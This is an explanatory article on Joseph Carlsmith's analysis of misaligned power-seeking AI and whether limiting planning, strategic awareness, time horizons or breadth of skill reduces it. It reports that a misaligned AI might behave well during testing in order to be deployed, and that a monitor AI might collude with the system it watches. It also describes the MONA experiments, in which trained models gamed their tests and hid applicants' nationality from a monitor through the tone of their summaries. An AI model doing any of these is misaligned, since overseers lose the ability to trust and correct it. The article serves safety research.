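# Carlsmith on limiting AI capabilities to prevent misaligned power-seeking

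## The report's argument and why weaker systems would seek power less

Misaligned power-seeking is a hypothesised failure in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system tries to gain or keep power that its designers did not intend it to have, because of problems with its objectives. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examined whether such failures could permanently disempower humanity. Most technical work on the problem tries to give AI systems the right objectives. Carlsmith also considered building less capable systems, which would have narrower skills, plan less far ahead or not plan at all. He thought these limits might well help, but saw problems with each.

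Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to help design Claude's character and the constitution behind it. He stressed in the post announcing the move that he spoke only for himself, and the author profile for his essays has a similar disclaimer.

### The six premises

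The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion, even if it doesn't match humans at everything. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A planner has strategic awareness if that model is accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. A language model that writes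 a business plan on request is not an agentic planner unless it chooses its output to promote some objective.

Carlsmith then lays out six claims about the period up to 2070. The percentages are his credences, each conditional on the claims before it.

1. Building APS systems will become possible and affordable (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways once in use will be much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
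4. Some deployed systems will seek power in these ways with severe effects, on the order of more than $1 trillion in damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity (40%).
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to human civilisation (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that do not fit the premises. He asked readers not to put much weight on the figure, since low and high inputs moved it between roughly 1% and 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In a talk in March 2022, he said he had become more worried, especially about premises 2 to 5. In a note added that May, he put his estimate above 10%.

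Limits on AI systems could weaken premises 2 to 5. If systems without planning or strategic awareness can do most of the valuable work, developers have less incentive to build APS systems, which weakens premise 2. Collections of highly specialised systems might have the same effect, and Carlsmith cites them in explaining why he leaves a 20% chance that premise 2 is false. If developers do build APS systems, narrow skills, short-term objectives and barriers to acquiring new abilities could weaken premise 3 by making it easier to ensure safe behaviour in the conditions a system actually meets. These limits could also weaken premise 4, since limited capabilities and time horizons are among Carlsmith's reasons for thinking that the damage might stay below a trillion dollars. By the same reasoning, weaker systems would be less likely to turn a costly incident into the loss of control that premise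 5 describes. None of these limits affects premise 1, which is about what people can build, or premise 6, which is about how bad disempowerment would be.

### What designers would have to achieve

Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and arises from problems with a system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned, since it was trying to do what its designers wanted. Not all misaligned behaviour involves power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of them because its objectives are faulty. People could suffer badly, but the harm is limited. The system's behaviour becomes misaligned power-seeking if it breaks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists when people try to take it off the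 grid.

A system is fully PS-aligned (PS stands for power-seeking) if it does not seek power in misaligned ways on any physically possible input, and practically PS-aligned if it does not do so on the inputs it will actually receive. "Input" here means information that arrives through the channels the designers intended, so the standard does not require good behaviour after someone has rewritten the system's internals. Carlsmith compares this to a soldier's loyalty, which need not survive arbitrary brain surgery.

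Practical PS-alignment is what ultimately matters, and it involves two tasks. Designers must shape the system's objectives so that they do not lead to misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs. Designers and other decision-makers must then ensure that the system receives only inputs from that set. The wider the range of inputs on which the system behaves well, the less they need to control what it receives, and vice versa.

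Carlsmith sorts the available tools by whether they control a system's objectives, its capabilities, or its circumstances, meaning the options and incentives it faces. He places myopia, or concern only with the near future, under objectives. He mentions preventing planning and strategic awareness as a way of controlling capabilities, but discusses it mainly in an earlier section on whether anyone will have strong incentives to build systems with those properties. The rest of his discussion of capabilities covers specialization, preventing dangerous improvements, and a general argument that applies to any reduction in what a system can do.

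### Why a weaker system has more reason to cooperate

Carlsmith's general argument is that people can more easily anticipate and correct the behaviour of a less capable system, including any tendency to seek power. Such a system is also worse at getting, keeping and using power, so it has a stronger incentive to cooperate with people and make do with the opportunities they provide.

The part of the argument about machines rests on the hypothesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with most goals. Survival, money, computing resources and protection from having one's goals changed all help too. Carlsmith's early illustration is an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world. The agents learned to take and lock blocks and ramps, although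 the researchers rewarded them only for hiding or finding. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is a weak basis for predictions about real-world systems, because the environment was simple and it is unclear how much planning the agents did.

Carlsmith argues that whether an agent seeks power depends on how hard the power is to get, which is why most people pursue goals without spending their lives seeking power. For most people, it makes little sense to devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, because it takes enormous effort and will probably bring little return. Yet most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. They want the money just as much in both cases, but the cheque is far easier to get. Reducing an AI system's capabilities makes power harder for it to get, and so gives it less reason to seek power.

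The same logic applies to ordinary employment. In his discussion of circumstances, Carlsmith supposes that he hires a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. This causes no trouble, because Carlsmith pays him for the work and gives him no access to the company's bank account, and the law makes theft risky. But if Bob were a better hacker, he might get into the account without anyone knowing, and if he were better at escaping detection, the law would deter him less. The example shows that restricted access and penalties work only against agents below a certain level of skill, so limiting capability helps keep these other safeguards effective.

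A calculation with illustrative numbers, which are not Carlsmith's, makes the argument more exact. Suppose a system assigns a value of 10 to continued cooperation, 100 to successfully seizing power, and 0 to trying and getting caught. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 100*p* on average, which exceeds the value of cooperating only when *p* is above 10%. At a 30% chance, an attempt is worth 30, so the system tries to seize power. If its capabilities are reduced until the chance falls to 5%, an attempt is worth only 5, and the system does better by cooperating even though its objectives haven't improved.

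More generally, if cooperation is worth *C*, success *S* and failure *F*, the chance of success at which seizing power begins to pay is

(*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

Lower capability reduces the chance of success. It may also reduce *S*, because a weaker system can do less with any power it gains. If success is worth 50 instead of 100, the threshold rises from 10% to 20%.

The argument also assumes that cooperation is worth something to the system. If *C* falls to 2, the threshold drops to 2%, and the weakened system with its 5% chance makes the attempt. If cooperation is worth no more than failure, any chance of success is enough. This could be true of a system that expects its operators to retrain it towards other goals or shut it down. Making success much more valuable also lowers the threshold. If success is worth 1,000 and *C* keeps its original value, the threshold is 1%.

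The system must also judge its odds of success well. One that has a 5% chance but believes it has 20% will try, and will usually fail. Some failed attempts would be harmless or even useful as warnings, but others could do serious damage. This creates some tension in the argument, since a less capable system may well be worse at judging its odds. Carlsmith's argument about human oversight is stronger in this respect, because people's ability to foresee and correct a weak system's behaviour does not depend on the system judging its odds correctly or having anything to gain from good behaviour.

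Carlsmith has since made the machine side more precise himself. In an essay of 2025, Carlsmith wrote that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some earlier work. It is not enough, he now argues, that an AI has *some* incentive to seek power. It goes rogue, in the central case, when its best rogue option beats its best non-rogue option by its own lights, and that depends on several things besides the chance of success:

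- satisfaction, or how good the best non-rogue option is;
- ambition, or how much the AI values the power it would get;
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way;
- failure aversion, or how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live on the run under another name. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, how much the money would be worth to her as a fugitive, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she fears prison.

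The calculation above covers all of this except inhibition. To add it, suppose the system dislikes the necessary deception enough to lower the value of success by 70, to 30. The threshold then rises to a third, and even the system with a 30% chance of success cooperates. Limiting capability is thus one of several ways to reduce power-seeking. In the 2025 essay's terms, it is a form of "option control", which changes what an AI can achieve, as opposed to "motivation control", which changes what it wants.

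Under this framework, limiting capabilities matters most when it keeps a system from becoming so powerful that it could take over the world easily and by many different routes. Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments for AI risk assume a system with that much power. Such a system can ignore the consequences of failure and can probably find a route that violates none of its inhibitions, so even slight ambition is enough for it to seek power. In a weaker system, the consequences of failure and the system's inhibitions matter again, and fairly imperfect motivations may be enough for good behaviour. The chance of success can also depend on several systems acting together. An AI that monitors another may have few dangerous options alone, but the two might have many together if the monitor approves what it should report. Weakening each system separately therefore doesn't guarantee that a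 group of them is weak.

### The dispute over instrumental convergence

All of this assumes that AI systems would want power if they could get it easily enough, and some philosophers deny that anyone has shown this in the form Carlsmith's larger argument needs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three easily confused claims: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently and catastrophically disempowering humanity. The argument for existential risk needs the third claim. Thorstad grants that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

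Some writers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. The best-known attempt is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad examines at length. It models an agent that moves among a finite number of states, collects a reward in each and discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state *s* is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

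where *V*\*(*s*) is the value of acting optimally from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E averages over the reward functions that the agent might have. Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the state with more options has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. "Most" has a technical sense: of all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour its rival. Shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself, so it offers very few options, and optimal agents will tend to avoid it.

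Thorstad raises three objections. First, the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove the further step to agents that grab resources at everyone else's expense. Second, the result seems too easy to defuse. If the single "off" state is replaced with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat the whole network much like being switched off, then counting options is a poor way to predict its behaviour. Third, what an agent would do if someone shuffled its values is weak evidence of what it will do with the values it has. This last objection looks the most damaging, because training does not assign values by shuffling them. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) make a related point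 in their review of the debate in *Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the important question is whether power would serve the goals that future systems actually develop, which may not be typical of goals in general.

Thorstad is less convincing on the informal case. He grants that training can instil somewhat wrong goals but doubts that the errors will be large enough to matter on this scale, citing language models' moral understanding. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But in 2021 Carlsmith already expected advanced systems to understand what people want from them. He thought the difficulty would be getting them to pursue it for its own sake. A model's account of what it would do is evidence that it understands what people want, but much weaker evidence that it will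 pursue it.

In the 2021 report, Carlsmith also answers the broader charge. He presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about what to expect "in general and by default", so exceptions do not refute it. He accepts that a misaligned planner that never considers seizing power could exist, and that training might produce one, since developers will select against any power-seeking they can see. His reservation is that such a system would have to keep passing over plans that would work, while knowing enough about the world to recognise that they would. He calls this "a delicate dance", and lists this part of the argument among the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead. His answer is fair but limited, because it makes the hypothesis an empirical question and he supplies little evidence.

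The case for limiting capabilities can hold even if this point is quite doubtful, because it requires only that some systems would seize power if the odds were good enough. This is a weaker premise than the argument for catastrophe needs. In the earlier calculation, a system whose inhibitions subtract more than 90 from the value of success is like Thorstad's honest citizen, who would not rob the bank even if escape were certain. Such a system cooperates whatever its chances, so limiting its capabilities does not affect whether it cooperates. If a system's inhibitions are weaker, its choice depends on its chance of success. Developers who cannot reliably infer a system's objectives from its behaviour or internal workings do not know which kind they have built.

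## Withholding planning, strategic awareness and long-term goals

Before an AI system seizes power to serve its objectives, it has to look for ways to achieve them by predicting the results of its actions. It must then recognize that gaining power is one of those ways, and judge that power is worth the drawbacks and the wait. A system that doesn't plan never looks for ways to achieve its objectives. A system that plans but lacks strategic awareness has no accurate picture of what power would do for it, so it has no basis for choosing a plan to gain any. A system with only short-term objectives may see how to gain power but have no use for it, because the benefits would arrive too late.

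### Doing without planning

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that systems without planning or strategic awareness will do most of the valuable work. At the level AI had reached in 2021, translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting human responses seemed to require neither, and automating science or engineering may not require them either. Developers might also avoid planning systems because of the danger, or because planning and awareness may give a system some claim to moral concern.

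Carlsmith also distrusts the inference that if humans do a task by planning, machines must too. He thinks the record of such claims is "quite poor". When he wrote, nobody could say whether language models like GPT-3 or the StarCraft program AlphaStar planned at all, though one might have expected writing complex code or playing StarCraft to take high-level planning. Self-driving cars also got by with little of the broad understanding of what is going on that driving might have been expected to take.

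Carlsmith still expects strong incentives to build AI systems that plan, though he uses "incentives" broadly. In his sense, if flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones.

Carlsmith's main reason is that planning is useful. It is a general way to get a chosen result in a complex, unfamiliar setting that allows little trial and error, and much of the work people want done, from running experiments to selling products, takes place in such settings. Leaving this work to humans, with AI systems as advisers, would lower the risk, but he expects pressure to automate it as slower humans increasingly limit what the systems can do.

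Planners may also be the cheapest systems to build with the available techniques. Many useful tasks have little training data, so developers may prefer one system that can learn new tasks quickly to a separate system for each task. The best way to build such a system could be to train a planner with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it to particular tasks.

Finally, planning could arise without anyone intending it. If developers optimise a system hard enough to predict text, it might start making and carrying out plans internally, and they might be unable to tell. Carlsmith thinks this is more likely the more useful planning is, so his reasons are not independent. He puts most weight on usefulness, and says it would be a substantial comfort to learn that APS systems have no unique advantage at the tasks people want done.

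Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed a draft for Open Philanthropy, argues in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that learning alone could in principle produce any useful behaviour that planning produces. AlphaGo chooses its moves partly by simulating how the game might continue, but a version without the simulations could play as well with enough experience. Garfinkel still accepts Carlsmith's conclusion, because experience is often scarce. A system that can simulate the results of its actions needs far less real-world practice, so ruling out planning would make many systems dramatically harder to build.

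Carlsmith replied that some tasks don't allow for the practice. He imagined a system that lands on a new planet and must build a working car from unfamiliar materials by a deadline. It is hard to see how it could do this without modelling its surroundings and comparing possible actions.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as planning. Garfinkel means using simulations to improve how a system responds to inputs. Carlsmith's definition also covers using a model to make a single decision, even if nothing in the system changes afterwards. On Garfinkel's definition, developers could withhold planning by choosing a suitable design, such as a feedforward network, which passes each input once through a fixed series of layers, but on Carlsmith's, the network might still plan within its layers. In the discussion under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel allowed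 that a feedforward network might conceivably plan in a loose sense, but only with a huge number of layers.

Garfinkel also said that the most relevant evidence on whether planning emerges by itself would be models that do dramatically better when they have more time to think. Language models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering now fit that description, which counts in Carlsmith's favour. The reviewers who gave a separate probability for premise 2 put it between 20% and 90%. Thorstad gave the lowest figure, and he too wanted a clearer account of agentic planning.

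A more recent proposal is to build powerful non-planning systems on purpose. Bengio and Mindermann (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call their version "Scientist AI". It would act as a guardrail for AI agents, estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause various harms and blocking the action if the risk exceeded a tolerance that people had set. It would also help researchers build still more capable AI, a task that Bengio and Mindermann consider particularly dangerous to hand to agents.

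Their methods for keeping agency out include using a training objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world, and restricting the system to counterfactual questions. A forecaster rewarded for being right could do well by making its forecasts come true, if they affect events. The first method gives it no reason to try, because the objective ignores real-world effects.

The Scientist AI proposal is a direct attempt to stop planning from emerging as a by-product, but Carlsmith argues that even a system that only makes predictions might do better by planning what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue. Its designers would therefore have to keep out a kind of thinking that could improve its answers. Used as a guardrail on agents that other people are building, a Scientist AI could make those agents safer, but it does little to remove the reasons for building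 them.

### Planners that do not understand their situation

If planning is too useful to give up, developers could try to restrict what a planner knows. As Carlsmith understood them in 2021, self-driving cars planned routes on a map and predicted how nearby traffic would move, but their models were too narrow to represent what would happen if the car resisted being switched off. Such a planner can still crash the car, but it can't work out that controlling its operators would help it.

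Many jobs require the same knowledge that makes a planner dangerous. Systems for business, military or political strategy have to understand how people respond, who controls what, and which ways they can influence events. Garfinkel gives the example of an autonomous weapon, which needs to predict that certain actions will kill people and that dead people can no longer act. It may be quite hard to build one that predicts this but cannot predict that killing its overseer would prevent the overseer from shutting it down.

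Carlsmith observes that the common practice of training language models on huge amounts of internet text is ill-suited to limiting a system's understanding of its own strategic position. Removing sensitive passages may not be enough, since a sophisticated system could infer strategically important facts from material that looked harmless to the people who chose it. For instance, a system with access only to maintenance schedules might work out when its operators intend to replace it.

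How hard it is to prevent strategic awareness may depend on where the planning comes from. If engineers design the planning process, Garfinkel is less confident that dangerous forms of awareness are unavoidable, though he still expects avoiding them to be very difficult. If planning emerges in training, he thinks preventing awareness would probably be very hard in some circumstances. Language models look like the harder case, because they acquire broad knowledge of human affairs before developers adapt them to particular jobs. This knowledge alone is not strategic awareness, but once a system can also plan, little stops it from using what it knows.

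### Short-term objectives

Myopia limits how far ahead a system's objectives reach without removing its ability to plan or its knowledge. Carlsmith regards planners with long-term objectives as the clearest examples of dangerous planners, because they have time to gain power that people are not offering them and then use it. They also have reason to make short-term sacrifices for later gains. For example, a misaligned system might put off pursuing its own aims and behave well throughout testing so that people deploy it and it can pursue them later. A system that cares only about this week would have no reason to do this, because the benefit would come too late. It would also have less reason to hold on to power once it had used it.

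Suppose, for example, that a system that seeks power does worse by 5 units a day for the first 30 days than if it had carried on as normal, and then does better by 20 units a day. An agent whose objectives reach only 7 days ahead would expect to lose 35 units by seeking power. If its objectives reached 60 days ahead, it would expect to lose 150 units and then gain 600 over the remaining 30 days, for a net gain of 450.

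Now suppose a more capable system needs only 2 days. The 7-day agent pays 10, collects 100 over the other 5 days, and gains 90. Its objectives reach no further than before, yet seizing power now pays. In general, if gaining power takes *d* days at a cost of *c* a day and then yields *y* a day, it pays for any agent whose horizon exceeds

*d* × (1 + *c*/*y*).

With these figures, the threshold falls from 37.5 days to 2.5 days. This illustrates Carlsmith's point that the timespans "short enough to be safe" can change with what a system can do in them. An extremely capable system might do great harm in a very short time. A system also might not measure time as its designers intended, since it might find ways to stop and restart its internal clock.

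Carlsmith thinks myopia might well help, but he sees two problems with relying on it. The first is that people and institutions have long-term aims, and will want AI systems to run factories and companies, manage scientific experiments and pursue political goals. Myopic systems could do parts of this work, and even draw up long-term plans for humans to carry out, but here too he expects competitive pressure to automate more of it.

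Developers may also be unable to make a system myopic. Much of machine learning works by searching for systems that perform well, without directly controlling their objectives. Carlsmith borrows an example in which developers train a system to find the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system might learn to look for green arrows, and nobody would notice until it was put in a maze where the arrow was somewhere else. Similarly, a system that performs well over short periods in training might do so in pursuit of a longer-term objective. Training on tasks with many sequential steps seems likely to produce long-term objectives by default. However, Carlsmith adds that myopia is a fairly coarse property, so it may be easier to instil and check for than most properties.

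### Experiments with short-sighted training

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a method that bears on both problems, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They were studying reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some reward hacks take several steps, with an early step that increases the reward only later, and these have the same structure as costly deception.

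In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that maximise the sum of present and expected future rewards,

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …,

where γ is a discount factor. The system can therefore learn to make a move purely because of what it sets up, even if no human understands why it works. MONA rewards each action only with

*I* + *A*,

where *I* is the immediate reward and *A* is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The system can still act with the future in view, but the foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this scheme, training gives the system no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does still have an incentive to win the overseer's approval for the current action, by manipulation if necessary.

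In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. The model earned reward according to how many of those tests the program passed. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to cheat. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting was somewhat artificial, since the researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

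In a second experiment, the model summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected each one from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore score at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored higher while almost never triggering the monitor, because it learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

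The monitor may not have taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden signal. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training began.

The third experiment used a grid world where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. With a long enough optimisation horizon, agents learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. MONA agents pushed in only one box, as intended. When the researchers started from an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA training removed this behaviour, which makes it less likely that MONA works only by keeping agents from discovering the hack. A fourth experiment, using a series of auctions,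 was inconclusive because ordinary training did not lead to stable collusion either.

MONA can miss good strategies that an overseer doesn't recognize as good. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. MONA training would have difficulty producing such a move, because an overseer would not have approved of it. MONA can still surpass human performance to some extent. If approval reflects an expert's accurate estimates of how well the expert would do from each position, perfect MONA training gives a policy at least as good as the expert's. In January 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the day, whose failures they thought people could still detect and fix.

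Developers also can't avoid this tradeoff by basing approval on results. When the researchers let a frozen model finish the loan task and used its score as the approval signal, the agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model acted on it. A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), shows the opposite problem, where a learned approval signal keeps the agent from cheating but gives it too little guidance to do the task. The study reproduced the contrast between MONA and ordinary training in the grid world, then replaced the ideal approval signal with learned ones. In small pilot runs, the best calibrated of these led to no observed reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval.

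MONA partly addresses the problem of demand, since it lets a system work on long tasks without rewarding it for distant results. It addresses the problem of training less well, because it removes only one source of long-term objectives and a system could acquire them elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with an instilled "character" might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. The experiments measured what the agents did in small, controlled settings and did not establish how far ahead their goals reached.

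### Long tasks and long-term goals

People use "time horizon" to mean both how far ahead a system's goals extend and the length of the tasks it can complete, so the two are easy to confuse. The best-known figures, in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measure task length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, records how long tasks take people and fits a curve to how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

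Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data as of October 2026. The horizon for 80% success is always much shorter. Newer models can handle longer tasks, but measuring their horizons is harder because, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges, even the enlarged task set contains relatively few tasks that the latest models of the time could not do.

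None of this shows that a model cares about the distant future. A system could finish a month-long project while seeking only approval for each step, and one that can barely manage ten minutes' work could have objectives about the next century. The figures bear on myopia indirectly, because customers want systems that can do longer tasks, and Carlsmith expects training for those tasks to produce long-term objectives. METR also measures tasks by how long they take a person, and an AI system may work much faster. If it can do thirty days of human work in two days, a goal that reaches only a week ahead still covers the five days after the work is done.

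## Narrow competence and preventing new abilities

A system that plans, understands its position and has long-term goals may still lack the skills to seize power. Carlsmith therefore considers building APS systems whose competence is as narrow as possible. His example is a system that excels at a particular kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy. It seems much less dangerous than a system that excels at all of these, and about as useful for curing cancer. Developers could automate the same range of work with a different system for each task as with a single system that can do or learn almost anything, which is what discussions of AI risk often assume.

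Lacking a few skills can be enough to keep an AI from trying to seize power. With the values used in the earlier calculation, seizing power is worth attempting only when the chance of success is above 10%. Suppose, again for illustration, that a plan has three steps: breaking into a network, persuading an employee to help, and hiding the stolen money. A generalist with an independent 60% chance at each step succeeds about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so it makes the attempt. A specialist that hacks equally well but has only a 10% chance at each of the other steps succeeds 0.6% of the time, so it cooperates.

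Carlsmith also mentions a variant in which the system has broad skills but plans with strategic awareness only on a narrow set of inputs. For example, a general assistant might plan this way when running a laboratory's experiments and handle every other request without planning. Its designers would have fewer situations to worry about, but they would need to know that the planning stays off elsewhere, which is hard to establish if they can't tell when a system is planning.

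### The case for specialists

Developers can optimise a specialised system more heavily for its one function. Carlsmith borrows Garfinkel's example of a phone, whose camera and flashlight are worse than the best separate ones. Human economies also benefit from the division of labour, and developers will probably be able to shape an AI system for a task much more thoroughly than anyone can train a person.

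Drexler (2019) based a model of advanced AI on this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*. In this model, which he calls comprehensive AI services, general intelligence belongs to a large collection of services, such as translation and engineering design. When a client needs something that no existing service provides, services that specialize in development build a new one, so no single system has to have every ability or rewrite itself to gain more.

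Drexler argues that focused components are the best way to build broad abilities. A system that learns about people only by driving may never learn that children chase balls, because they rarely do so on roads, though they often do in playgrounds. A separate component that models human behaviour could learn this in one setting and provide the knowledge to many applications. He also doubts that anyone could train a single undifferentiated system to converse, drive and do AI research equally well. It is unclear what inputs, design and objectives would make it learn each task efficiently.

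Language models have since weakened this last argument. A single training objective, predicting text, turned out to cover almost every subject people write about, and developers can adapt the resulting model to many jobs.

### The advantages of generality

Carlsmith gives four reasons why people may want general systems anyway. First, employers prize workers with broad skills, such as chief executives, generals and flexible personal assistants. This evidence is only suggestive, since farmers also have broad skills, and automating farming doesn't require a robot farmer. Second, general systems may cope better with change. A factory owner who redesigns a product would rather not buy new robots. Third, general systems can be cheaper to create and store, which is why people carry a phone even though a dedicated camera takes better pictures. Finally, they avoid coordination problems. One assistant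 who handles email, scheduling and travel is easier to work with than three who must keep each other informed.

The shortage of training data, which may favour planners, also favours general systems. Developers don't have a million examples of well-designed railway systems or effective chief executives on which to train a specialised system, so they may have to adapt a general one. OpenAI had already done this with GPT-3 by 2021, training it to predict text of all kinds and then fine-tuning it for programming.

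Carlsmith notes that systems made this way could still end up quite specialised. However, the safety argument for specialisation depends on what a system can do, not on its job, and a system with a narrow job can have broader competence. For example, a programming assistant adapted from a general model could be good at persuasion even if it never has to persuade anyone.

Events since 2021 mostly fit the case for generality. By late 2026, general-purpose models lead in most fields, including programming and mathematics. Specialised systems still excel at some tasks with plentiful data, such as hurricane forecasting. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model whose forecasts can give an extra day of warning. According to Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, it had been the most accurate publicly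 available guide to storm tracks that year in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific, beating even the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Forecasters are increasingly using AI (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

Weather forecasting is unusually well suited to specialised systems because agencies have kept detailed records for decades and forecasts can be checked against actual storms within days. The hurricane model is also narrower than anything Carlsmith means by a specialised APS system, because it does not plan or represent its operators. Its success is better evidence that systems can do valuable work without planning than that a planning system with narrow skills can compete with a general one.

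### Specialists in combination

A group of narrow systems may not itself be narrow. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning with separate modules. One predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, and another generates plans that should have high predicted earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical. Once a plan passes, a fourth breaks it into tasks and assigns them to other systems.

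None of these modules needs to be trying to maximise the company's earnings within legal and ethical limits, but the combined system does pursue that objective, using planning and strategic awareness. The company designed this system to plan, but Carlsmith separately warns that complex interactions between modules might also produce goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed.

The separation does give people places to intervene. For instance, real judges could replace the module that predicts their verdicts and block a plan before anyone carries it out. Without them, the module that generates plans could cause harm even when it works as intended. A search through thousands of plans for ones with high earnings will tend to find some that are profitable because they are illegal, and the checking module will let through any whose illegality it fails to detect. Carlsmith cautions that a human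 in the loop makes little difference if their work doesn't meaningfully constrain the system.

Drexler warns of a similar danger in his own model, where coupled services might develop unintended and risky agent-like behaviour. He adds that no sharp line separates agents from other systems. In the earlier example, three specialists that each have a 60% chance at their own step would together have the same 22% chance of success as the generalist. They would still need a common aim, or a coordinator to give them one.

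Some dangerous plans need only one skill. A system that is very good at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely without being good at anything else. Carlsmith also lists systems that design a new virus, control automated weapons or manipulate people well enough to swing an election. This is partly why his definition of advanced capabilities covers narrow systems. It also complicates the cancer research example, since a system that knows enough general biology to find a cure might know enough to design a pathogen. Specialization offers the most protection when the useful skill is very different from any dangerous one and when seizing power would take several skills.

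### Aguirre's proposal and Carlsmith's reply

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a rule that would allow some broad systems as well as narrow ones. Aguirre, a physicist, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at levels that match or exceed the best humans. He wants governments to prevent anyone from building systems with all three, by capping the computing power used to train and run AI and by making developers of such systems strictly liable for any harm. Developers of more limited systems could qualify for protection from this liability.

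He calls systems outside the forbidden combination "Tool AI". The chapter *Engineering the future* treats systems with only one of the properties as the least problematic. Examples are a bidding bot that acts by itself but has a narrow task and modest ability, and AlphaGo, which is highly capable but narrow and easily controlled. Systems with two of the properties are more widely useful but would take major effort to manage. People could also combine components into a system that is general and highly capable as a whole, provided none of the components came close to AGI and humans could monitor and control how they worked together. This resembles Carlsmith's company with the human judges kept in place.

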